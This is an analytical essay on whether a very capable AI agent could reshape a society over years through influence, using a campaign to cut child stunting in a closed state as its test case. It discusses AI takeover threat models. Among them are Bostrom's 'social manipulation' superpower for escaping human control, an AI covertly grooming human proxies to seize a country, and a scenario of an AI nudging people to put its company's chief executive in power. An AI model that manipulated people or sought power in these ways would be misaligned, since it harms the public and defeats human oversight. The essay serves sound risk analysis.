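# Can a very capable agent change a society over years by influencing its leaders, activists and public?

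## What is being asked, and how success would be measured

An influence campaign is a planned effort, over years, to change what people believe or do through communication, advice, training or funding, without force. Governments, churches, charities and political movements have long run such campaigns. Some had large effects, and many had no detectable effect. People have done most of the planning so far, but an artificial intelligence (AI) system might one day do it instead, and far better. Could an agent that reasons, plans and communicates much better than the best humans (a "capable agent") change the conditions of a whole society through such a campaign within several years?

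### Where the claim comes from

The best-known version of the question comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks in *Superintelligence* (2014) what would allow an AI system to gain power. He lists six abilities that he calls "superpowers", two of which concern influence. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes "strategizing" as the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, and "social manipulation" as the ability to win support, escape human control and encourage people to take a desired course of action. According to the guide, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An agent could be better than every living strategist and still fall well short of that standard, and it could still lose to a security ministry with thousands of staff.

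Bostrom's own AI takeover scenario also did not depend on years of political work. He accepted that a system might hijack political processes, but thought this might be needlessly slow for an agent that could build its own machines.

Later writers gave persuasion a larger role. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from researchers and company heads. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects superhuman persuasion to arrive well before superhuman general intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, raised the possibility that a system could gain vast power just by sending emails, because it would know exactly which words will make people do what it wants. Other experts in the collection imagine an AI system making itself indispensable to key decision-makers, or winning over the public through emotional attachment. These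 statements are opinion and conjecture, some of it openly labelled "maybe", so they show that informed people take the claim seriously but don't establish that it is true.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most of the mental tasks that humans do, a quantity on a single scale of general mental effectiveness, and skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The definition of a capable agent is close to the third sense, with communication added. If intelligence meant effectiveness, a more intelligent agent would by definition be more effective at changing societies, and the claim would need no evidence.

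"Influence" also needs a definition. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper about AI agents that act on one another, treats influence as changing behaviour through the target's reasoning instead of by physical force, and divides it into persuasion, deception and coercion. This report excludes coercion by threats of violence. It includes deception, because the question is what an agent could do, not what it ought to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a different, moral distinction between manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments that leave people authentically endorsing their new beliefs.

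### Three routes, and what the agent brings besides ability

A campaign can work through leaders, activists or the public. Leaders can change policy directly, so that route consists largely of advice. In a request reprinted by Econlib (2013), Vipul Naik asked for a letter advising Kim Jong-un on how to improve living conditions in North Korea. The writer was to assume that Kim cares about Koreans' welfare but will not start any reform likely to get him killed in a coup. Naik took the idea from the economist Milton Friedman, who used to write to autocrats with advice on reform. The request shows that an adviser needs to know both which reforms would raise living standards and which of those the leader could survive.

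Activists are people who organise for change from outside the government. A campaign can train them, pay for their work and help them plan. It can also use broadcasts, smuggled films or online conversations to change what large numbers of ordinary people know and want. This is the least direct route, because a change in public opinion still has to affect what the government does.

On any of these routes, the agent may also have money, permission to speak to a minister, and a thousand copies of itself working at once. Each of these advantages can produce results without better reasoning. A central worry in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) is that the gains from persuasive AI could go to the corporations, political campaigns and states that already have the most resources, even though each message may have a modest effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*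 (2025) estimates that the world already spends perhaps ten billion dollars a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising. Outperforming one person with few resources would therefore be weak evidence that the agent reasons better.

The fair measure is the agent's ability advantage, meaning what it achieves beyond a well-funded and competent human organisation with the same resources. Matching resources is difficult because an extra copy of the agent might cost very little, while an extra trained employee costs a salary. The organisation should have as many workers as the agent has copies if the aim is to measure the value of superior ability, but not if the aim is to estimate how much the agent would change in practice, since cheap copies are part of what it would bring. Barak and Edelman, who expect diminishing returns to intelligence in long-range strategy, add in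 *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that human rivals will have AI tools of their own by the time such an agent exists, so the comparison should be with people who use those tools.

### A test case

One example is a closed authoritarian state whose government controls the press, restricts travel and foreign contact, and does not tolerate organised opposition. The capable agent has ten years to make child stunting fall faster than its existing trend. A child counts as stunted when its height is more than two standard deviations below the median for its age in the World Health Organization's growth standards. The main causes are poor nutrition and repeated illness early in life.

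Stunting is a good measure because surveyors can check it with a measuring board, and because it can improve without the country's ruler losing power or even being embarrassed. But a closed state decides who may measure its children, and several good harvests can reduce stunting even if no one intervenes.

The agent has perhaps five to seven of the ten years to get the policy changed. Surveys usually cover children under five, and much of the damage happens before the second birthday. A food programme that starts in year eight comes largely too late for children who are already past their first birthday, and they make up about two of the five one-year age groups in the final survey.

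Some invented numbers will help. Suppose that 30% of young children are stunted at the start, and that the trend alone would bring this to 25% by year ten. With a competent human organisation at work the figure would be 23%, and with the capable agent 20%. Three different claims can then go by the name of "changing a society":

- Some change is possible. Because of the campaign, something in the country differs from what it would have been. A crackdown on foreign radio would satisfy this claim, and so would a rise in stunting.
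- The intended change is possible. Stunting ends below 25%, because of the campaign.
- The agent achieves what a competent human organisation could not. Stunting ends below 23%.

Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. If a charity persuades a dictator to accept a feeding programme, that supports the claim that intended change is possible, but if anything it weakens the claim that such work needs a superhuman agent. An experiment in which an AI system out-argues people is evidence of the system's ability to persuade, but it doesn't measure effects on a society, such as whether better-fed children grow taller.

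### How anyone would know

In the example, stunting falls from 30% to 20%. This is a drop of ten percentage points (the difference between the two percentages), or one third of the starting rate. The campaign's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Stunting would have been 25% without the campaign, so the effect is five points, and the ability advantage is three points.

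Researchers can't observe the 25%, so they have to estimate it from the earlier trend or from similar countries. An error of a few points in that estimate would be enough to account for the whole result.

Experiments get round this by creating a comparison group. In a field experiment, researchers work in ordinary life instead of a laboratory and let chance decide who receives the treatment. For example, a coin toss could decide which districts get the new nutrition adviser. With enough districts, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them estimates the adviser's effect. Researchers call this a treatment effect, a term the political scientist Alexander Coppock defines in his book on persuasion. When the outcome is an attitude or a behaviour, the average difference in percentage points is the persuasion effect. Researchers can't randomly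 assign the fate of fifty dictatorships, so for the largest questions they look for natural experiments, in which an accident of history or geography determines who receives the treatment. For example, a mountain range might block a foreign radio signal from some villages and not from others. If the villages are otherwise alike, this is roughly equivalent to choosing by coin toss which ones receive the signal.

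Histories of single campaigns offer more detail but are prone to selection bias, the error that comes from choosing cases for reasons connected with how they turned out. Suppose a hundred advisers each tried to reform an autocracy and five succeeded. If historians write books about the five successes and five spectacular failures, someone who reads them all will conclude that advisers succeed half the time, when the true rate is one in twenty.

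### Five steps, multiplied

To reduce stunting by any one route, the campaign must reach people, persuade them and make the change in their views last. That change must then lead to action or policy, and the policy must work. Psychologists have long divided persuasion into steps like these. As Chaiken (1980) recounts, much earlier research assumed that a speaker or a message changes opinions by affecting either reception (whether people attend and understand) or yielding (whether they accept what they have taken in). William McGuire listed twelve steps, beginning with exposure to the message (summarised by The Communication Initiative). These schemes describe how a message affects one person, but a campaign to change a country must also affect budgets and clinics.

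The chance of success is the product of five conditional probabilities, each being the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have succeeded:

$$P = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{persuade} \mid \text{reach}) \times P(\text{last} \mid \text{persuade}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{last}) \times P(\text{work} \mid \text{act})$$

The condition after each bar includes all the earlier steps. If each of the five steps has a probability of 0.5, the product is about 3%. At 0.8 each, it is about 33%. If one step has a probability of only 0.05, the product cannot exceed 5%, even if the other four are certain.

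The same multiplication works for quantities. If broadcasts reach 20% of adults and move opinion among listeners by five percentage points, national opinion moves by one point. If half of that effect persists after a year, the remaining shift is half a point.

These figures are not forecasts. A well-known weakness of the method is that dividing a project into more steps can make it look hopeless. With a probability of 0.8 per step, the same project has a 33% chance of success if divided into five steps and 11% if divided into ten. Estimating each step's probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps succeeded helps guard against this. A ruler who has already listened, agreed and stayed convinced for three years is far more likely to act than a ruler picked at random, so the probability for that step should be higher.

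If a human organisation has a 0.5 chance of success at each step in the chain, its overall chance is about 3%. An agent that persuades perfectly but is otherwise no better would raise that to 6%, while an agent with a 0.8 chance at every step would raise it about tenfold. So the agent's advantage depends much less on eloquence than on whether greater ability also helps with getting access, keeping an official's support through a reshuffle and running a food programme in poor districts.

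### Several routes at once

If the three routes are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^3$.

| Chance at each step | One route | Three independent routes |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps at 0.5 | 3% | 9% |
| All five steps at 0.8 | 33% | 70% |
| One step at 0.05, the rest certain | 5% | 14% |

The figures in the right-hand column are too high for most real countries. They assume the routes are independent, meaning that failure on one doesn't change the chances of the others, but a single government can close all three in a week. A law like North Korea's of December 2020 against outside culture, described in USIP's *Increasing Information Access for the North Korean People*, can frighten listeners, expose the people who carry banned films, and make foreign contacts dangerous for officials. Suppose there is a 50% chance that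 the state stays open enough for any route to work, and that otherwise all three fail. Each route can still have a 33% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 70% to 48%.

The routes also share their last step, because the same ministry has to deliver the food whoever wins the argument. If that ministry has a 5% chance of managing it, the total chance of success is at most 5% however many routes the agent uses, so the 14% in the table no longer applies.

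Influence through one route can also help another. An article in East Asia Forum (2017) claimed that an informed North Korean population will "inevitably" produce activists, dissidents and senior officials who turn against the regime. That is a strong prediction to make without figures, but the mechanism is plausible. People persuaded by the broadcasts may never change policy as members of the public, but a few may do so later as organisers or deputy ministers.

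The same mechanism gives a ruler a reason to refuse advice. Lankov says in *Lankov on North Korea and the Subversive Truth* that North Korea's leaders believe Chinese-style liberalisation would let in news of South Korean prosperity, which could bring them down. An adviser who recommends opening the economy while a related campaign broadcasts across the border confirms that fear. Suppose advising the ruler has a 33% chance of success on its own. The agent adds a public campaign with a 10% chance, which alarms the ruler and cuts the adviser's chance to 20%. Even if the two are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is now 28%, lower than with the adviser alone.

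## Arguments about how far intelligence helps with long-term plans

The usual argument for fearing advanced AI includes the claim that AI systems would gain power and resources more easily than people do, because they would be far more intelligent (as restated in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*). If that is true in general, it should also be true of a ten-year campaign against child stunting. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman disputed this in 2022, arguing that intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches.

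### Short-term work and long-term strategy

The argument begins by distinguishing short-term goals from long-term ones. A short-term goal leads to a product that someone can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a computer program or a mix of shares to hold for a week. A long-term goal, such as raising a country's output over a generation, requires planning across years and large numbers of people, and nobody can judge the plan with confidence until someone has carried it out. Cutting stunting in a closed state is a long-term goal, although parts of the work are short-term, such as developing a recipe for fortified flour, which a nutritionist can assess right away.

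Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI system that pursues long-term goals and far outperforms humans in many fields. They claim it would have no decisive advantage over people who use AI systems for short-term work. They argue that predictions become more uncertain the further ahead they look, and that no skill can remove this uncertainty, especially when the outcome depends on many people who are hard to predict. A sophisticated model beats a simple rule of thumb by a wide margin on short-range predictions, but its advantage shrinks over longer periods and eventually disappears. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions regular enough for a rule of thumb and questions too uncertain for any method to help. They also note that Swedish chief executives and parliamentarians score lower on cognitive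 tests than doctors do.

They call large social systems "chaotic", but add in a footnote that they don't mean this in the full mathematical sense. The argument is strong against any plan that needs particular people to take particular actions in year seven. But some outcomes in year seven are fairly predictable. Children who eat well and avoid repeated infections in their first two years will be taller on average than children who don't, whoever is minister of health. A campaign could rely on regularities like this, and predict what ministers will do only a short time ahead.

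Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that strategies with no short explanation work outside games, and they doubt that a sensible company board would accept one. They imagine two companies. In the first, human managers take advice from an AI system, which might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will win market share. The managers can follow the reasoning now and check the market share later. In the second, an AI chief executive pursues a strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by working through an enormous tree of moves and replies. The board would have to trust it blindly for years.

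A dictator who fears a coup has even more reason than a board to refuse advice he can't understand. A capable agent trying to influence leaders would therefore probably have to work as an adviser and explain its plans. This may limit the agent less than it seems to, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding it (Barak and Edelman note that undergraduates now learn the quantum mechanics that took several scientific revolutions to discover). The agent could search through thousands of possible food programmes and bring the minister one that takes a page to explain. But it would have trouble persuading the minister to adopt a plan that would appear to be failing for its first four years.

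They are more dismissive about persuasion. They write that anyone who has tried to take a bone from a dog knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps. But dog trainers do get the bone, by offering something better and repeating the exercise for weeks. The example shows that arguing with a dog is useless, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

The AI tools that human rivals would have by then matter a great deal in a contest over who rules the world. But Barak and Edelman's own footnote on chess suggests that the protection these tools give may be temporary. Teams of a human and a chess program beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the programs' next big jump in strength, presumably because the human had nothing left to add. An agent trying to reduce childhood stunting would also face fewer rivals.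 A security ministry will resist anything that threatens the regime, but it has no particular reason to oppose a reduction in stunting.

### What has changed in AI training since 2022

Part of the essay's argument depends on how developers trained AI systems at the time. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results, had then achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Barak and Edelman attributed this to dead ends. If every step risks one, the chance of reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. At a 5% risk per step, a system gets through 100 steps about 0.6% of the time, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

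This premise about the state of the field is out of date. Companies now routinely train language models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing long tasks such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. This works partly because the models start out competent. If each step carries a 0.5% risk of a dead end, a system finishes 100 steps about 61% of the time, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from. It finishes 1,000 steps less than 1% of the time, so the shortage of successes remains an obstacle, but on much longer tasks than before.

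Barak and Edelman's claim that training favours short-term work is also much weaker now for tasks that take hours or days, but only slightly weaker for campaigns that take years. They observed that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned to predict one word at a time and so never accepted a bad word now for the sake of better ones later. A model rewarded for a whole task can learn to make that trade. By their definition, however, repairing a program is still a short-term goal, because a computer can test the result the same day. Developers cannot train a model on long campaigns in the same way, because they cannot run a country for ten years, score the result and start again.

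### How far ahead a perfect reasoner could see

The argument from unpredictability applies however an agent is trained. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) ask what an agent with unlimited mental ability, but still subject to the laws of physics, could predict about a chaotic system. In such a system, like the weather, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Simulations of the atmosphere are useful for about ten days, after which historical averages for the place give better forecasts. Instruments have limited precision, and quantum physics sets a minimum uncertainty.

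The limit has a simple form. Let $\delta_0$ be the error in the agent's knowledge of the situation today, and let $\lambda$ be the rate at which errors grow. After a time $t$ the error is

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}.$$

The forecast is useful until this reaches the largest error the agent can tolerate, $\Delta$. Setting $\delta(T) = \Delta$ and taking logarithms gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

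If $\Delta$ is the error of a simple baseline, such as the historical average, then $T$ is the predictability horizon, the time beyond which the forecast is no better than the baseline.

Because of the logarithm, long forecasts require extremely accurate measurements. If errors double every month, $\lambda$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per month. An agent that measures the present a thousand times more accurately can then forecast $\ln 1000 / \ln 2$, or about ten, months further ahead. Another thousandfold improvement adds ten more months. Heninger and Johnson write in a note that reducing the initial uncertainty brings only logarithmic returns.

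| Errors double every | Gain from measuring 1,000 times better | Improvement needed to see ten years further |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 10 weeks | About $10^{157}$ times |
| Month | 10 months | About $10^{36}$ times |
| Year | 10 years | About 1,000 times |

The bottom row shows how much depends on $\lambda$. If errors in some matter double only once a year, a thousandfold improvement covers the entire campaign. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ for a society, and it probably has no single value. Forecasts of next year's births are usually close, while a forecast of who will win a palace quarrel may be useless within a week. The formula also assumes that errors grow exponentially, which may not hold for messy systems. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that it is harder to prove anything about such systems.

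They also say that some things remain predictable in a chaotic system, often including its averages, even when its particular path is not. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day next July, but July will probably be warmer than January. Similarly, an agent could plan around how often harvests fail or how long ministers usually keep their jobs. In some chaotic systems, though, even the averages drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. After a coup, for example, the average tenure of the old ministers may be little help in predicting how long the new ones will last.

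Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to individual people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though it isn't known whether the whole brain does. If some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, they suggest, an agent would find it harder to control anyone precisely over the long term. That seems right, but a campaign seldom needs such control. If 500 district officials each have a 60% chance of going along with a feeding programme, the agent can expect about 300 to do so without knowing which ones.

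### Steering without a long forecast

Several commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* at LessWrong, a forum for discussion of reasoning and AI, objected to the chaos argument on the grounds that predicting the world is different from acting on it. People can't reliably predict the weather, but they find ways to handle it. A good pinball player can't foresee the ball's path for long, but keeps the ball where the flippers can still reach it. One commenter suggested that a sensible user would ask an AI system for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

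A little arithmetic shows how much correction can achieve. Suppose the campaign drifts away from its plan, and any deviation doubles each month. Every month the agent measures the deviation, with an error of at most one point, and cancels what it has measured. At most one point is left over, which grows to two points before the next correction. This can go on for ten years without the agent ever forecasting more than a month ahead. In general, correcting every $k$ months keeps the deviation below $2^k$ points:

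| Time between corrections | Largest deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 |
| 3 months | 8 |
| 6 months | 64 |
| 12 months | 4,096 |

The agent also needs enough influence to make the correction. If it can cancel at most $c$ points a month, a deviation of $x$ becomes $2(x-c)$ by the next month, which is smaller than $x$ only when $x$ is below $2c$. A deviation above $2c$ grows every month, even if the agent knows exactly what is going wrong.

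An agent that corrects its plan as it goes doesn't need a long forecast, but it does need frequent information and continued access, and a closed state controls both. National surveys of child height are years apart, so the agent would need faster information, such as clinic records or food prices in local markets. The government can also expel the adviser or cut the telephone line. As a commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* wrote, a chaotic system stops behaving as you directed once you lose your connection with it.

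In the same discussion, one commenter called chaotic systems "steerable" because small causes have large effects in them, so an agent that knows the system well enough can redirect it with very little force. Another replied that this fails when other people are steering too. Opponents who get information sooner and react faster can undo a clever intervention with much less intelligence than it took to design. They can also make some decisions at random, so that the agent can't plan around them. For example, a police chief who reads reports on foreign contacts every week and bans some of those contacts at random would be a serious obstacle to an agent that hears from the country once a month.

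Weather is a discouraging precedent. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on whether hard computing problems would hold AI back, repeats a saying that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. The remark was about weather and dates from around 1950. Forecasts have improved enormously since then, but nobody controls the weather.

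Another objection on LessWrong was that Heninger and Johnson conflate whether an agent is nearly omniscient with whether it is far more capable than any human. The commenter imagined an AI system equal to ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each working at a hundred times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies. It still couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead, but it would plainly outperform humanity. The point is correct, but most of the superiority in this example comes from numbers and equipment, so it is weak evidence about the ability advantage. If neither the agent nor a human organisation can forecast more than three months ahead, that advantage has to come from what the agent does within each three-month period.

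### Small advantages that add up

Gwern argues that intelligence could help a great deal with long-term plans, because small advantages compound. In 2016 the strongest chess program had a rating of about 3,358, against a peak of 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. By the standard rating formula, the program's expected score against him would be about 94%, counting each draw as half a win. If it won 94% of games, its chance of winning a five-game match would be about 99.8%. Gwern makes a similar point about outcomes that are the product of several factors, such as success in science, which depends on motivation, intelligence and creativity. A small advantage in each factor multiplies into a large advantage in the outcome. The same holds for the five steps of a campaign.

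Much smaller advantages add up as well, but slowly. A player who wins 55% of independent games wins a match of five about 59% of the time, and a match of 101 about 84% of the time. An agent that is slightly better than a human organisation would therefore benefit from a campaign with many small contests, such as separate decisions by hundreds of district officials.

The stronger player in a five-game chess match can lose two games and still win. In a five-step campaign every step has to succeed, so a 94% chance at each step gives only a 73% chance overall unless the agent can repeat failed steps. If a proposal is rejected, the agent can bring a better one next month, but if the police arrest its local contacts, it may not get another chance. Whether a small advantage grows or shrinks therefore depends largely on how often the regime allows a second attempt, and a careful agent would act more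 slowly to avoid irreversible mistakes.

Gwern also recommends changing the problem. Engineers whose warehouse robots navigate poorly can paint lines on the floor instead of building better robots. An agent that can't tell which harvest will fail could persuade the ministry to store grain in every district. This takes competence and access but not remarkable foresight, and a good human adviser might well suggest it too.

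A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay argued that the burden of proof is on them, because they have to show that there is no long-term strategy that humans can't match, while an AI system needs to find only one. This is logically right, but the agent must also recognise the strategy before trying it, which brings back the problem of judging a ten-year plan in advance.

### Slightly better persuasion, applied widely

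Perhaps the agent doesn't need deep strategy. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay that grew out of a debate between the essayist and a friend, tries to find the lowest level of persuasive ability that would let an AI system take over a country. The friend argued that the market for power is close to efficient, because ambitious people already compete for every opening and society notices new tricks and adapts to them. The essayist replied that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte all took over countries, so a more capable agent could too. The agent would choose several human proxies, help each of them rise, and put more effort into the ones who made progress.

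The obvious reply is that those men were lucky to live when they did. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opportunity, but argues that an AI system can also wait for one, and can help to destabilise a country. It also argues that recruits should be easy to find, since some people have already damaged their own lives under the influence of chatbots, and that the heads of AI companies may be easier to win over than most people because they expect good things from what they have built.

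Individuals have sometimes gained enormous power, but a list of those who succeeded has a selection bias, and the essay itself says that most people with such ambitions fail. These leaders also had armies or other means of organised violence, so their careers are poor evidence about influence without force. Someone who takes over a state may still be unable to get its clinics to work.

Using many proxies is more promising, but the essay leaves out the added risk of exposure. If each proxy has an independent 1% chance of rising to high office, there is a 63% chance that at least one in a hundred succeeds. If each also has an independent 2% chance of exposure, there is an 87% chance that at least one is exposed. In a police state, one confession can lead investigators to the others. The agent could keep the proxies ignorant of one another, but then they couldn't cooperate.

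Waiting for a crisis is also less likely to work when there is a deadline. If a useful crisis has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten years. The stunting campaign needs its policy by about year seven, which lowers the chance to 30%. A crisis that makes the government open to advice may also cause food shortages.

Readers of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* disagreed about how far AI could surpass humans at persuasion. One suspected that evolution had already improved human persuasion quite a lot, because it helped our ancestors reproduce. Mathematics did not help them in this way, so AI might have more room to surpass the best humans in mathematics than in persuasion. The same reader cited AI systems' success with written arguments as a reason to doubt this. Another reader pointed out that cult leaders use drugs, group pressure and physical presence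 as well as words. An agent that works through text would lack the first three unless it recruited a charismatic person to supply them.

Alex Kastner, a mathematician who contributes to the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote a scenario in which an AI system helps its company's chief executive rise to political power. The system works all over the internet at once, nudging individuals in ways that suit what it has learned about their emotions. Kastner thinks such a system might have a big chance of success even if its political skill only matched that of the best humans, provided it also knew what every important person wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them.

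Only the political skill in that list is clearly an ability. Knowing what everyone wants depends heavily on access to their data, and influencing them all at once depends on running many copies across many platforms. Kastner also stresses that the chief executive begins with power and prestige and "is not some random guy". That starting position matters a great deal, because if the nudges multiplied a candidate's odds by ten, someone with a 10% chance would then have about a 53% chance, but someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance would have only about 1%. In a closed state, most people may have no access to the open internet, so the method would work much better on officials with foreign contacts than on the public.

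### Statecraft may need practice

All these replies depend on a capable agent being good at running campaigns. But it might have to learn this the way a surgeon learns to operate, by doing it many times and seeing what happens. Chess programs became superhuman with the help of enormous numbers of practice games, and as Barak and Edelman note, a program can return to an earlier position and try a different move. An agent could not rerun a campaign in a real country this way.

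The feedback is also very slow. Suppose an agent wants to find out whether strategy A, which succeeds 10% of the time, is worse than strategy B, which succeeds 20%. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 200 campaigns of each kind. If each campaign took ten years and the agent ran fifty at once, in fifty countries that all behaved alike, the test would take eighty years. Most useful differences between strategies are probably smaller than a doubling, and real countries would not behave alike.

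It can be hard to judge whether a campaign worked, even after it ends, so someone who learns from past cases may learn the wrong lesson. Barak and Edelman observe that leaders who succeed in one place often fail in another that looks much the same, as Steve Jobs did when he left Apple and founded NeXT. They add that it can be hard to tell success from failure, even in hindsight, and give Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, as their example.

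An agent would have some ways to make up for slow feedback. It could read every available memoir, archive and evaluation, which no human adviser has time to do, although the archives contain far more about famous campaigns than about ones that failed unnoticed. It could share each lesson with all its copies at once. It could also break a campaign into parts that give faster answers. A conversation shows within minutes whether an official is interested, and a trial in twenty districts shows within a year or two whether a food programme reaches children. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposed simulating a person accurately and trying many arguments on the simulation. This might work for a single official. But a simulated country would be only as accurate as the agent's theory of that country, so the agent would learn little new from practising on it.

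If practice matters this much, the agent's advantage over humans would vary by task. It might become far better than any human at holding a conversation or designing a feeding trial, because it can attempt these thousands of times, but stay close to the human level at judging how a regime will react to the combined effect of everything the agent has done. A human organisation that has worked in the country for twenty years could judge that reaction better, at least at first.

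## Models of how authoritarian rule holds and changes

An adviser trying to judge how a regime will react needs to understand what keeps its ruler in power and what could remove him. Political scientists and economists have built simple mathematical models of both. The models leave out most of what matters in any particular country, but they help an adviser tell whether a ruler is refusing because he misunderstands, in which case a better argument might persuade him, or because refusing is in his interest.

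### Whom the ruler has to please

Selectorate theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, defines the selectorate as the people who have an institutional say in choosing the leader. It defines the winning coalition as the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. This coalition may be about half the voters in a democracy and a few hundred officers and officials in a dictatorship. The theory predicts that leaders with larger coalitions will put more emphasis on effective public policy.

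Suppose, for example, that a ruler has $100 million a year to spend in a country of 10 million people. He can divide the money among his coalition's members, or he can pay for a nutrition programme worth $20 to each inhabitant. The programme's total benefit is $200 million, twice its cost.

| Size of winning coalition | Private reward per member | Value of programme per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $20 |
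| 100,000 | $1,000 | $20 |
| 5 million | $20 | $20 |
| 8 million | $12.50 | $20 |

If a ruler who depends on 1,000 people spent the budget on the programme instead of paying them directly, each would get a benefit worth $20 instead of $100,000, and any rival could promise to restore the payments. The programme becomes the better way to buy support only when the coalition exceeds 5 million people, which is the budget divided by the benefit per person. If a capable agent designed a programme worth ten times as much for the same money, the break-even point would fall to 500,000, still 500 times the size of this ruler's coalition.

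However, he doesn't have to spend the whole budget on his supporters. Suppose that the selectorate has 100,000 members and that a rival would also need only 1,000 of them. Someone who helps the rival into office then has about a 1% chance of a place in the coalition he finally settles on. The rival can offer $100,000 each in the first year, but very little after that. If both men would rule for ten years and the present ruler pays $x$ a year, a supporter stays loyal as long as

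$$10x > 100{,}000 + 0.01 \times 9x,$$

which requires about $10,100 a year. The ruler can therefore keep his coalition for some $10 million and do what he likes with the other $90 million. He may put it in a foreign bank, but if he cares about children's health, as Naik's letter-writer was to assume of Kim Jong-un, he can also spend it on them without endangering himself. An adviser could also pass some of the benefits through the coalition, for example by having army-owned mills supply the fortified flour. This would cost more per child, but it would give the generals a reason to defend the programme.

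The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), by Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone, re-estimated the main results with a corrected method and found that the most important ones did not hold. Large coalitions and democracy usually occur together, and the original method could not separate the effects attributed to coalition size from those of democracy. The researchers who developed the theory accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size still predicts which goods a government provides.

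Comparing districts within one country avoids part of this difficulty. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that districts with small winning coalitions received more private goods, such as maize vouchers, while those with larger ones had better access to health care and electricity. The districts may have differed in other ways, and both researchers helped create the theory. The example also suggests that private goods can be useful to the poor, since a family can eat maize bought with a voucher.

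### How long the ruler expects to last

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson gives a more hopeful reason why a selfish dictator might govern well. He compares a "roving bandit", who robs a place and moves on, with a "stationary bandit", who settles down and takes a regular share as taxes. People have little reason to invest under roving bandits. A secure stationary bandit collects a share of whatever people produce, so he gains from keeping the peace and providing public goods that raise output.

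This incentive depends on how long the autocrat expects to rule. According to Olson, he gains by confiscating any asset whose total value exceeds the tax it would yield over his remaining tenure. If a mill is worth $1 million and yields $80,000 a year in tax, he gains more by seizing it unless he expects to rule for at least twelve and a half years. In a later Spanish version of the article, Olson adds that uncertainty over the succession is another reason autocracies rarely perform well economically for more than a generation.

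Child nutrition is a poor investment by this standard. A child who eats well this year will pay no income tax for at least fifteen years, so even a fairly secure ruler may never see the revenue. Fertiliser can pay for itself at the next harvest. An adviser who wants to reduce stunting might do better to recommend fertiliser on fiscal grounds and let the extra food reach children as a side effect.

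Olson's account also assumes that the ruler wants revenue. The economist Tyler Cowen objects in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that Stalin and Mao were also stationary bandits but did not behave like profit-maximisers. A ruler who puts ideology before revenue may destroy his own tax base, and an adviser who appeals to his budget will have misjudged what he wants.

Long tenure doesn't seem to improve government either. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) found that the longer a leader stays in power, the more public goods and freedoms decline, and the larger the share of rewards that consists of private goods such as opportunities for corruption. This doesn't refute Olson, because his argument is about the years a ruler still expects to serve rather than the years already served. It does suggest that an adviser has better prospects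 with a new leader than with one who has ruled for two decades, though the study also found that tenure matters less than coalition size.

### When growth threatens the ruler

A reform that makes a country richer can still leave its ruler worse off if it strengthens the people who might replace him. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, call this the "political replacement effect". New technologies and institutions often erode the advantages of those already in power, so rulers may block them. In the model, rulers block change when political competition is limited but their hold on power is insecure. They are unlikely to do so when competition is strong or when they are so entrenched that nothing threatens them.

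Suppose office is worth 100 to a ruler and a reform would raise its value to 120. The chances below are invented to represent the three situations.

| Ruler's position | Chance of survival without reform | Chance with reform | Expected value without | Expected value with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched | 99% | 98% | 99 | 118 |
| Insecure, limited competition | 90% | 70% | 90 | 84 |
| Strong competition | 50% | 48% | 50 | 58 |

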